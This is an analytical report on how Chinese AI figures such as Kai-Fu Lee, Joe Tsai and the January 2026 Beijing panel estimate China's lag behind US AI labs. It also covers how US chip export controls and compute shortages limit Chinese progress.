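# Chinese estimates of the US AI lead and the compute limits on catching up

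## How an AI lead is measured and what US chip controls restrict

Between 2024 and 2026, a number of people who build, fund or study AI in China publicly estimated how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. These are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and do work such as programming. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American developers, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are among the leading Chinese ones. Most of the speakers accept that the frontier models, the most capable at a given date, have been American, but they disagree about the size of the lead and whether it will last. Many attribute the gap mainly to a shortage of advanced AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of those chips, and the US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022.

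The statements are hard to compare, partly because the speakers use different units and partly because the list of chips China could buy kept changing.

### Three ways to state a lead

People most often measure an AI lead by how many months ago the best US models reached the level of today's best Chinese models. "Six months behind" then means that the best Chinese model is about as good as the best American model was six months ago. People also use the phrase to forecast that Chinese labs will need another six months to reach today's American level. The two figures agree only if Chinese labs improve as fast over the coming months as American labs did over the past ones, and speakers seldom say which they mean.

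A capability gap is the difference in ability between the best US and Chinese models on one date. Usually it is a difference in points on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with scored answers. The gap and the lag are related in a simple way:

capability gap ≈ lag × points that the best US models gained per month during the lag

On an invented benchmark where the best US model gains one point a month, a Chinese model with a six-month lag is six points behind, which most users would hardly notice. If US progress speeds up to five points a month, the same lag becomes a gap of 30 points, perhaps the difference between a model that helps a programmer and one that can do the job alone. The gap can grow even while the lag shrinks. If the lag falls from 12 months to six as US progress speeds up from one point a month to five, the gap grows from 12 points to 30. Someone who says China is catching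 up, based on the lag, and someone who says it is falling behind, based on the gap, could both be right about the same two models.

Other speakers instead give a probability that a Chinese developer will overtake the Americans by some date, such as 30% by 2030. This probability can't be calculated from the current lag. A follower can stay close behind by reading the leader's papers, seeing which products work and training its own model on the stronger model's outputs (distillation), but these methods do very little to help it get ahead. Someone can therefore consistently estimate a lag of three months and a 5% chance of overtaking. Probabilities are also hard to check afterwards, because a 30% forecast is compatible with either outcome and "overtake" could refer to one benchmark, one company or the whole field.

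### What public models and benchmark scores miss

Outsiders can compare only released models, and the leading US labs have stronger unreleased ones. This was already the case in 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August but did not release it until March 2023. During those seven months, anyone judging OpenAI by its public models would have underestimated what it had.

Chinese labs have unreleased models too, so what matters is the difference between the two delays:

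true lag = public lag + US release delay − Chinese release delay

If Chinese labs release models six months after comparable US ones, but US labs hold a model back for five months before release and Chinese labs for one, the true lag is ten months. If both hold their models back equally long, the lag between releases is the true lag. Outsiders rarely know either delay, and commercial pressure or safety testing can change them. Public comparisons probably understate the US lead, but by an unknown amount.

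Benchmark scores often make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. By the time a follower trains its model, it can see from the leader's results which tests matter and collect training data that resembles them. Sometimes the test questions themselves have leaked into the training data. Distillation can have a similar effect, because a copied model tends to do best on the kinds of task its developer chose to copy, and many of those are also the kinds that people test. Developers also choose which scores to publish. Any benchmark with a maximum score hides differences near the top, so two models that score 96% and 97% may be far apart on harder work. The scores still have some value, but a lag measured on fresh or private tests is more trustworthy than one taken from a launch announcement.

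### What AI developers use compute for

Compute is the processing power available for training, experiments and serving users. Training here means the long run that produces a finished model. Experiments are the many smaller runs, most of which fail, that researchers use to find out which data, designs and methods are worth using in training. Serving users, or inference, means running the finished model each time someone asks it something. Many chips can do all three jobs, so a lab with a popular product has to choose between using them for customers and using them for research.

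For the training run there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and its active parameters are the ones it uses to process each token, which is a word or a fragment of one. For each token, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per active parameter.

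The rule works well for Meta's Llama 3.1. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the figure Meta reported. An Nvidia H100, the chip Meta used, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 16,000 of them would need around ten weeks. With 4,000 chips, the same run would take about 40 weeks. A model of the same size that used a tenth of its parameters for each token would need a tenth of the compute, which is a large part of why labs with few chips like that design.

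The formula covers one successful run over a fixed body of text and none of the experiments before it. It also misses much of the later training in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed, because writing the attempts also takes compute. A low figure for a final run is therefore a poor guide to the total compute the lab needed.

A compute ratio, one side's compute divided by the other's, means little without a date and a kind of compute. If one lab has 100,000 chips and another has 50,000, the ratio is two. But if each needs 40,000 chips to serve its users, they have 60,000 and 10,000 left for training and experiments, so the ratio for developing the next model is six. A Chinese lab head who calls chips the binding constraint is claiming that the chip shortage sets the pace of progress, so more money or engineers would change little.

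### US export controls from October 2022 to December 2025

US export controls restrict Chinese access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules. In October 2022 it began to require a licence for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, which cut Chinese buyers off from Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100. The same rules covered equipment for making advanced chips in China, so that Chinese factories could not easily make substitutes.

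The 2022 limit applied only to chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with neighbouring chips. Nvidia promptly designed products for China that fell just outside it.

| Chip for China | On sale from | What Nvidia cut | What stopped sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Late 2022 | Link speed between chips, from the A100's 600 gigabytes a second to 400 | October 2023 rule |
| H800 | 2023 | Link speed between chips, from the H100's 900 gigabytes a second to 400 | October 2023 rule |
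| H20 | Early 2024 | Processing power, to about 15% of the H100's | April 2025 licence requirement, relaxed that summer |

The A800 and H800 kept essentially all of the originals' processing power for AI work, so for about a year the controls did little to limit a Chinese lab that could buy H800s. BIS closed this loophole in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed test and looking mainly at total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of roughly 15,800, and the new rule restricted data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more.

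At the same time, BIS tightened the rules on chipmaking by adding more types of machine and extending the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China. BIS restated that requirement in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

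Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the 2023 rule. It is a poor chip for training, but its memory is faster than the H100's. Memory speed largely determines how fast a model can generate answers, so the H20 is good for serving users.

In December 2024 BIS restricted more chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The following month, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have licensed advanced chips worldwide by tiers of country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also changed its policy on China more than once. In April 2025 it required licences to sell the H20 there, which stopped sales. By August it was granting those licences in return for 15% of the revenue, but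 Chinese regulators were by then telling companies not to buy the chip.

Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. In December, he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and faster memory.

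### Which Nvidia chips China can buy in December 2026

The rules now allow a Chinese company to buy weaker cards that stay within the US limits and, with permission from both governments, the H200, but in practice it can get very few of either.

The US side of the H200 arrangement is based on a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before the rule, officials refused licences for such chips by default. They now judge applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800, and AMD's competing MI325X also qualifies. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not (the B200 has a TPP of around 36,000), so officials still refuse licences for them by default.

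The conditions are strict. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, and exports may not delay American orders. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test each shipment on US soil. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, and *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the 25% tariff presumably applies when they enter.

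Nvidia and AMD applied to the US government to export 3.4 million chips and received licences for about 800,000, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian account of a Bloomberg story. Tencent, which owns the WeChat messaging service, got permission for 150,000, and Alibaba got 75,000 out of 950,000.

Beijing has restricted Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips more tightly than Washington has. In July 2026 Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why. The total might be less than 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The first deliveries followed in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*,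 reported that each company had to keep most of its US allowance outside the mainland. The Chinese government wants to reduce dependence on American technology and protect Chinese chipmakers, so it wanted companies to keep the H200 for training and to serve users with Chinese processors where they could.

By early November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 sat in Hong Kong awaiting import approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Scarcity has raised prices in mainland China, where a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan at the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier.

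On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed H200-family chips to China and planned no further shipments. She gave no reason, and it is unclear whether the halt is permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter to 25 October.

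At last year's mainland price of roughly $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips, only a tenth of the reported stock in Hong Kong. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the stock estimate, which comes from two unnamed people, may be too high. The figure of roughly 10,000 chips per company is the better guide to what Chinese labs can use at home, and it is lower than the 16,000 that Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

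That leaves the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that complies with the US rules. In October, BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported that the three companies had ordered more than three million of the cards, worth over $35 billion at list price. Orders of that size suggest that the companies expect Beijing to let the cards in, but Nvidia may not be able to make enough of them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* relays a report that puts total Chinese demand at $70 billion, twice the October figure, and deliveries at 1% of that, or about 60,000 cards at list price. Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, but a US rule of November 2026 now restricts that too.

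## Kai-Fu Lee's estimates from 2024 to 2026

Kai-Fu Lee has given a numerical estimate of the US lead at least eight times since 2024. Lee is a computer scientist who trained in the United States, worked for Apple and Microsoft, and ran Google's business in China before founding an investment firm, Sinovation Ventures, in 2009. In March 2023 he founded 01.AI, a Beijing startup that began by training its own language models.

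Lee gave his first figure, which was for 01.AI alone, at a Fortune conference in Hong Kong, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming*. Six months later, according to NBC DFW, he gave private equity investors an estimate for Chinese models in general. Reuters interviewed him in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek released a reasoning model that it said it had trained cheaply on less advanced chips. Free Malaysia Today published the interview as *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder*. The blogger mvark transcribed a November 2025 Bloomberg interview in *Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race*. *How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World* (2025) is a transcript of a talk he gave at Stanford University that December.

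Three of Lee's figures date from 2026. He gave one to the consulting firm Capgemini, in an undated interview that mentions an Anthropic programme launched in April (*Open vs. closed AI models*). He gave another to Bloomberg's Mishal Husain in September and the latest to *Fortune Daily* in November. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered the November figure in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*.

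| Date | Audience | What Lee said | What he was measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Fortune conference (Hetzner) | From eight years to under 12 months within a year | 01.AI against US companies such as OpenAI |
| September 2024 | Private equity investors (NBC DFW) | Six to nine months; about 15 for weaker models | Chinese language models against US ones |
| March 2025 | Reuters (Free Malaysia Today) | "probably three months behind in some of the core technologies", ahead in others | Separate technologies |
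| November 2025 | Bloomberg (mvark) | "trail by three to six months" | Foundation models, the large general ones that applications build on |
| December 2025 | Stanford seminar (*How the Rise of AI in China Can Benefit the World*) | Everybody arrives within "a window of 6 to 12 months" | The time between the first and last leading labs, US and Chinese, to reach a future milestone |
| After April 2026 | Capgemini | Six to nine months behind, 90% to 95% as capable | Chinese models against US ones |
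| September 2026 | Bloomberg's Mishal Husain | About six months, down from three to four years when ChatGPT appeared | China against the United States |
| November 2026 | *Fortune Daily* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) | Six to 12 months | Chinese open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) against those of OpenAI, Anthropic and others |

### Whether the lag grew from three months to six

The US lead probably did not double in the 18 months between the Reuters figure and the Husain figure, even though the second is twice the first. Lee told Reuters that China had previously had a "six to nine month gap and behind in everything", but he limited the new figure of three months to some core technologies, while the 2026 figures are for whole models. He put China ahead in infrastructure software engineering, which includes getting large numbers of chips to run a model efficiently. A lab could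 be ahead there, three months behind in training methods and still release a model that is six months behind overall.

Every estimate Lee has given since September 2024 of the lag for Chinese models as a whole includes six months, so they are all consistent with a constant lag. He is also imprecise about his past estimates. In November 2025 he told Bloomberg that he had been saying three to six months for a year and a half, but 14 months earlier he had said six to nine. The initial lags he cites also differ, from three to four years for China in late 2022 to eight years for 01.AI in early 2023, although 01.AI was then a new company with no models.

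The lag may have grown slightly since 2025, but Lee's ranges are too wide to show a change of two or three months. His estimates went as low as three months in 2025. In 2026 none has gone below six months, and the latest goes up to 12. He told Husain that the lag has been narrowing over the longer term.

The Capgemini interview is the only one of these in which Lee put a number on both the lag, six to nine months, and the capability gap. He put Chinese models at 90% to 95% of the capability of American ones but did not say what scale he was using. If the lag explains that gap, American models must be improving by only about 1% a month. That could be true of average scores on older benchmarks where every good model is near the maximum. Such slow improvement is hard to believe on the most difficult work, so the percentage is not much use for comparing the models on that work.

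### Why Lee thinks Chinese labs can follow cheaply

Lee thinks the lag is short mainly because scarcity led Chinese engineers to use chips better. He told Capgemini that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth of what the top American companies spend on training. They redesign their models to need less computation, rely less on CUDA (Nvidia's software for programming its chips) and aim for a very good model instead of the best one. DeepSeek is his usual example. In remarks collected on an interview archive's page, *Kai-Fu Lee*, he said Chinese companies are "poor" and "have to squeeze everything, otherwise they couldn't even do experiments".

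Chinese labs can spend a tenth as much on a nearly equal model partly because they are following US labs, so the difference in spending overstates their efficiency. At Stanford, Lee said that once a US lab releases a new technique, other labs work out how it was done, find another way to a similar result or "just distill the models". The US lab has already paid for the failed experiments. Waiting also saves money. Lee said that the cost of running a model falls fivefold a year, and if training costs fell as fast, a lab that trained an equivalent model six to nine months later would pay 30% to 45% as much. A lab trying to take the lead would not get either saving.

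Lee doesn't seem to expect China to take the lead. He told *Fortune Daily* that the United States is "way ahead" on breakthroughs, and told Bloomberg in November 2025 that a world-changing Chinese breakthrough was unlikely.

Unusually, Lee blames a shortage of money more than US export controls, and he has grown more dismissive of the controls over time. In March 2025 he called them a "double edged sword". By December he was calling them a "nuisance", arguing that few Chinese companies wanted to train on the American scale and that ByteDance could train abroad. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said they had "failed" and attributed any chip shortage to frugality or insufficient supply. He has admitted that he once thought the controls might work, because training takes so many chips.

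This account fits startups better than it fits the largest companies. In 2026 Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could evidently afford far more Nvidia chips than they could get. However, they may have wanted many of those chips for serving users, which Lee says Chinese chips can do, though not very cost-effectively.

### 01.AI stopped training the largest models

01.AI is a better example of a company that ran short of money. It started with a reasonable supply of chips. Rai (2024) reported in *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* that 01.AI had stockpiled Nvidia processors ahead of US restrictions, received more H100s from Alibaba, one of its investors, and added some H800s. Lee said that the H100s had been "legally brought into China". Late in 2024 he said that 01.AI had needed only 2,000 chips and about $3 million to match OpenAI's GPT-4o five months after its release. Like most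 such figures, the $3 million probably leaves out the cost of earlier experiments.

Lee told Bloomberg in May 2024, "When GPT-5 comes, we will be steps behind." He added that 01.AI cared more about affordable models than enormous ones.

Then 01.AI stopped trying to build the biggest models. Lee told the Stanford audience that the company had briefly had the best model in China, about 14 months after its founding. But he said American labs were heading for trillion-dollar training and Chinese labs for billion-dollar training, and he "saw no prospect of raising a billion dollars". He called the decision a pause and said the company could resume the work later. In July 2026 he gave a slightly different reason, that training costs had changed after DeepSeek's success, according to Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026). He also said that only a few companies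 with practically unlimited resources could still build models from scratch.

01.AI now sells business software that runs on whichever open model is best. Lee has named DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen as examples. In July 2026 he called Moonshot's Kimi K3 "excellent" and said 01.AI would use it. The company took in $15 million in 2024, gets half its business from clients outside China and may go public in 2027.

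Lee therefore gains if customers and investors believe that free Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones. There is no obvious sign that the coming share sale has led him to lower his estimates, since he no longer has a frontier model to promote and his 2026 estimates put China slightly further behind than his 2025 ones did. But he seldom says what tests his figures are based on, so outsiders usually can't check whether they are too low.

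### Market share without the best model

Lee thinks Chinese developers can do well without catching up. He compares the American labs to the iPhone and Chinese open-weight models to Android. Apple perhaps makes more profit than all the Android manufacturers combined, he told Capgemini, but Android has far more users. He likewise expects the closed American models to earn more and the open ones to reach more people. "I don't think open source models will win," he told the TED AI conference in October 2025, as VentureBeat reported, because more of the money would stay with closed models.

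This is a prediction about market share, and it could come true even if Chinese models still lag. Most buyers want a model that is good enough for a particular job, and many jobs get no harder as models improve. Suppose American models become able to handle a shop's customer complaints in January, and Chinese models lag by six months. Until July the shop has to pay the American price or do without. From then on either model will do, and the cheaper Chinese one has the advantage. So the lag determines how long American labs can charge extra for each new ability. That also explains why Lee expects them to make most of the money, since the newest abilities are often the most valuable and for some months nobody else sells them.

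How many buyers switch depends on the price difference. Lee told Capgemini that Chinese models can cost a sixth to a tenth as much as American ones. In July 2026, according to Fortune (2026), a million tokens of output cost $50 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $15 with Kimi K3 and 87 cents with DeepSeek V4. Kimi K3 cost a bit less than a third as much as Fable 5, and DeepSeek V4 about a fifty-seventh. Lee's range lies between the two, but the discount on Kimi K3 is much smaller than he suggests. Prices per token are only a rough guide, because one model may need several times as many tokens as another for the same task. If Chinese models get more expensive as they get better, they will lose some of their price advantage just as they become good enough for more valuable work.

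The phone comparison has other weaknesses. A phone that is a year behind still does nearly everything its owner needs, whereas a model that is a year behind may be unable to do the job at all. Some buyers also want the best model whatever it costs. Lee sells AI products to chief executives, for whom $500 a month is trivial, and says "we always recommend to use the best models". But many of these executives refuse to send company data to someone else's servers. For that reason, not because of price, they have to favour open-weight models, which a company can run on its own machines. Within China, Chinese models would have most of the market almost regardless of how far behind they were, because Beijing bars foreign ones.

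Lee himself raises a more serious problem. He told Capgemini that Windows became dominant because its sales paid for further development, which brought in more sales. He sees American labs starting to do the same, with revenue from products such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code paying for more compute and therefore better models. If that made the lag longer every year, cheap Chinese models would be good enough for a shrinking share of the work. His argument could still hold with a lag of six months or even 12, but only if the lag eventually stopped growing.

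### Joe Tsai's estimate of two years

Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, estimated a much longer lag in April 2024. According to Le in *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development ‘by two years’*, he said China was two years behind the United States and that the chip restrictions had "definitely affected" Chinese technology companies, including his own. He expected China to make its own advanced chips in the long run.

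A week earlier, Lee had put 01.AI less than 12 months behind. The two estimates may not conflict, because Tsai was describing the whole Chinese industry and Lee was describing one startup that he thought was unusually efficient. They also had different incentives. Lee was raising money for 01.AI that spring. Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, was speaking on a podcast hosted by the head of Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund and owned almost 2% of Alibaba (Norges Bank Investment Management's *Alibaba co-founder and Chair*). He had little to gain from overpromising to a large shareholder.

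Tsai has since talked more about how many people use AI than about whose models are best. At the University of Hong Kong in November 2025, he said that adoption and scale of use were the true measure of success, according to HKU Business School (2025). When a Stanford business student asked him in March 2026 whether the American or the Chinese approach would win, he did not estimate China's lag and said the winner would be the society where the most people use AI and benefit from it (Stanford GSB, 2026). But he also called a really good large model very important in the race among companies.

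Joe Tsai's definition of winning suits Alibaba's business. In Dubai in early 2026, he argued that developers who only make models struggle to earn money from open ones, and that companies that own the whole chain of AI technology have the advantage (Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026)). Alibaba gives Qwen away and rents out computing power, so it can make money when customers run Qwen on its servers, even if an American lab has a better model.

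## The January 2026 panel of Chinese lab leaders in Beijing

On 10 January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told an audience in Beijing that there was a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company in three to five years would be Chinese. He called even that estimate very optimistic. Two months later, Alibaba's Joe Tsai declined to pick a winner when asked a similar question.

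Lin was speaking at the AGI-Next summit, which Tsinghua University held with Zhipu, a Beijing startup also known as Z.ai. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged English translation of the talks and the panel that followed. The other panellists were Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie; Yao Shunyu, who had recently left OpenAI for a senior research job at Tencent; and Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, gave a talk but did not join the panel, and DeepSeek did not attend.

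The moderator, Li Guangmi, ended by asking how likely it was that a Chinese team would lead, and what would have to change first.

| Speaker | Chance that a Chinese company leads | Obstacles he named |
|---|---|---|
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | "quite high" | Chipmaking machines, chip software, too few paying business customers, reluctance to take research risks |
| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | 20% | Much less compute, most of it committed to customers; cautious investors |
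| Yang Qiang, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | No figure, but optimistic, especially about consumer products | Businesses' reluctance to pay, corporate culture |
| Tang Jie, Zhipu | No figure, but "gradually getting better" | Weaker research in company labs, a business environment that leaves too little time for it |

No panelist estimated how many months Chinese labs were behind. Yao came closest when he said that Chinese teams can basically work out a proven technique within a few months.

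### How 20% became "less than 20%"

Many news reports reported Lin as saying "less than 20%", including The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* and OODA Loop's *China AI has ‘less than 20%’ chance to exceed US*. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says "I think it's 20%". Of two other English versions, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) has "20%" and Wallstreetcn's *China's "Four AI Giants" Rarely Share the Stage* (2026) has "about 20%".

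The reporters may have been right, though. *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, a CNN analysis by Liu, quotes Lin as saying "Below 20 percent" and adding that 20% was already very optimistic. He may have said something like "within 20%", which the transcribers tidied up. The difference hardly matters, because someone who calls 20% very optimistic presumably thinks the real chance is lower. The number is best quoted together with that remark.

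Press reports also changed the panel's remarks in ways that matter more. Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, describes Lin's figure as the odds that a Chinese company would leapfrog the American leaders "through fundamental breakthroughs". Li had asked only who would lead, which a company could do by improving on other people's inventions. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributed the figure to researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and startups, but Lin was the only panellist who gave a number, and Tencent's Yao was much more hopeful. The Decoder reported that Yao thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years, but that period came from Li's question.

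Yao and Lin may disagree less than it seems. "Quite high" could mean 30% or 70%. Earlier in the panel, Li asked Yao which company was most likely to lead if a new way of building AI emerged in 2027, and Yao answered "Probably still OpenAI". He can hold both views if he thinks a Chinese company could overtake the inventor later, as he says happened with electric vehicles. But Chinese carmakers could get the parts they needed, whereas Chinese AI labs can't freely buy the best chips.

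### Tang Jie on whether the gap is growing

Tang had been gloomier in his talk earlier that day. He said recent Chinese open-source releases might lead people to think China had overtaken the United States, but that "our gap might still be widening", because American models are mostly closed.

Tang's conclusion is stronger than this argument supports. The developer of a closed model keeps its learned numbers private, but anyone who pays can use the model and compare it with a Chinese one. In eWeek's version of the quotation, Tang also refers to unreleased models, which hide part of the US lead. But for the gap to be widening, American labs' unreleased models would have to be getting further ahead of their public ones, and Tang gave no evidence of that. He may also have meant that Chinese researchers can't learn much from models they can't inspect, which would be a reason for the gap to grow.

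Tang's warning still deserves some weight because he gave it the same week that Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong, and the founder of a newly listed company has an obvious reason to say that the gap is closing. But he also wanted government help, and Li closed the panel by calling for more compute and capital for Chinese AI. Speakers who want more support have some reason to emphasise how far behind China is.

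### How serving customers crowds out research

Lin based his 20% partly on compute. He said US compute might exceed "ours" by one to two orders of magnitude (10 to 100 times). It isn't clear whether he was comparing the two countries or companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba, and outside chip counts are a better guide to the totals. His comparison of how each side uses its compute is more useful. He said American labs put a huge amount into research on the next generation of models, while "delivery" takes up the vast majority of Alibaba's.

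Delivery mostly means serving users, but it may also include building models that customers request. Lin said in his talk that phone makers had asked for a model of three to four billion parameters, because seven billion was too big for them and 1.8 billion too small. Alibaba's cloud customers also need many smaller products, such as filters for unsafe content.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American lab has a million chips and uses half of them for customers, while a Chinese lab has 100,000 and uses 90% of them for customers.

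| | American lab | Chinese lab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Serving customers | 500,000 | 90,000 | 5.6 |
| Research | 500,000 | 10,000 | 50 |

A tenfold difference in total compute has become a fiftyfold difference in research compute. In general:

research compute ratio = total compute ratio × (US research share ÷ Chinese research share)

With the same shares and a hundredfold difference in the total, the research ratio would be 500.

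The result depends heavily on the share of the Chinese lab's chips that customers use, which Lin did not specify. The research ratio falls to 25 if that share is 80% and rises to 100 if it is 95%, and "the vast majority" could mean either. Lin's account therefore makes it plausible that the research gap is much larger than the total gap, but it is too imprecise to calculate the size of the research gap.

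The example also shows why a fairly small delivery of chips could matter a lot. Another 10,000 chips would increase the Chinese lab's total by only a tenth but would double the number it has for research. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received roughly that many H200s by November. Beijing wants them to keep those chips for training, which makes sense if Lin is right about where the shortage hurts most.

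Letting customer demand crowd out research is partly a business decision. Alibaba could turn some customers away and give researchers the chips that would have served them. But an American lab that wins more customers can spend the revenue on more chips, while a Chinese lab may have the money and still be unable to buy them. A popular product could therefore leave a Chinese lab with less compute for research than an unpopular one would.

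### Lin's case for scarcity

Lin also argued that having few chips has advantages. He asked whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor, and said that rich labs sometimes waste chips training things that turn out to be useless. A poor lab has to design its algorithms together with the systems that run them, which a rich lab has little reason to do.

The invented numbers support his point about incentives. If both labs found a way to serve the same customers with 20% fewer chips, the American lab would free 100,000 chips and have a fifth more for research. The Chinese lab would free only 18,000, but its research supply would nearly triple, from 10,000 chips to 28,000. The American lab would then have about 21 times as many research chips as the Chinese lab, down from 50 times. Engineers at the Chinese lab therefore have far more to gain from improving efficiency, at least if the savings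 don't attract more customers.

Yang Zhilin gave a real example in his talk at the summit. According to ChinaTalk's summary, Moonshot doubled its token efficiency by using Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. This means roughly that its model learns as much from half the text. That is a big gain for one method, but it is small beside a research compute ratio of 50. American labs can also make the same improvement because Muon is public, and the gap narrows only if they don't.

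Scarcity also limits what a lab can find out. Lin said that his team didn't have the resources to run every experiment for its early models on a model with seven billion parameters, so it used one with 1.8 billion. A run on the smaller model takes about a quarter of the compute for the same amount of text. All labs experiment on small models first, but a lab that can seldom run the larger test will find out later, or not at all, which ideas stop working at full size.

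Lin's boldest suggestion was to design the next model and the next chip together. A chip built for one kind of model can be faster and cheaper to run than a general one, but its designers have to guess years ahead what that model will look like. Alibaba had a chance to try this in 2021. Its chip team needed three years to bring out a chip. The team asked Lin whether models would still use the Transformer by then, the design behind almost all large language models, and whether they would still handle images and sound as well as text. He replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Both were still true of models five years later, and he told the audience he deeply regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

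He seemed to blame the missed chance on poor communication, since neither side understood the other. Betting on the Transformer was also a hard decision in 2021, and it looks easy now only because the architecture lasted. A joint design would not have got Alibaba around the export controls by itself. A chip begun in 2021 would have been ready in about 2024, when US rules already restricted the machines a Chinese factory would need to make it.

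Tang had another reason to think that compute might matter less in future. He expected that adding more training data would cost more and bring smaller gains, and he wanted labs to judge themselves by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in ability per unit of investment. He was confident that a new and more efficient approach would appear in 2026, and hoped that Zhipu would find it. Diminishing returns would help a follower, because the leader would gain less from its extra chips. But the search for a new approach also takes compute. Li noted that leading labs' compute grows about tenfold each year, which lets them run more experiments and makes it more likely that one will succeed.

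### Explanations other than compute

Some of the obstacles Yao listed amount to a shortage of compute. The clearest case is lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns onto silicon. China doesn't make the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and US controls restrict what its chip factories can import, so the factories struggle to produce enough good AI chips. Yao also complained about software, which limits compute because a Chinese chip without good programming tools gives a lab less usable compute than its specifications suggest. He thought solving these two problems would be a huge help, since China already has plenty of electricity and infrastructure.

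Finding business customers is a more separate problem. Yao said that American companies are more willing to pay for AI, so many Chinese developers of business products look for customers abroad. He also explained why many American customers pay extra for the best model. In his example, an employee on $200,000 a year has ten tasks a day. The best model can do eight or nine of them and a weaker one five or six, but the employee doesn't know in advance which ones the weaker model will get wrong, and so has to check everything. This is a good objection to Kai-Fu Lee's argument that cheap, good-enough models will win most users. It is strongest for difficult work where mistakes are expensive.

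More chips would not make Chinese companies more willing to pay for software. But weak demand could add to the compute shortage, because a lab with less revenue can afford fewer chips. This effect matters less while US and Chinese rules, rather than money, limit how many chips a large company can get.

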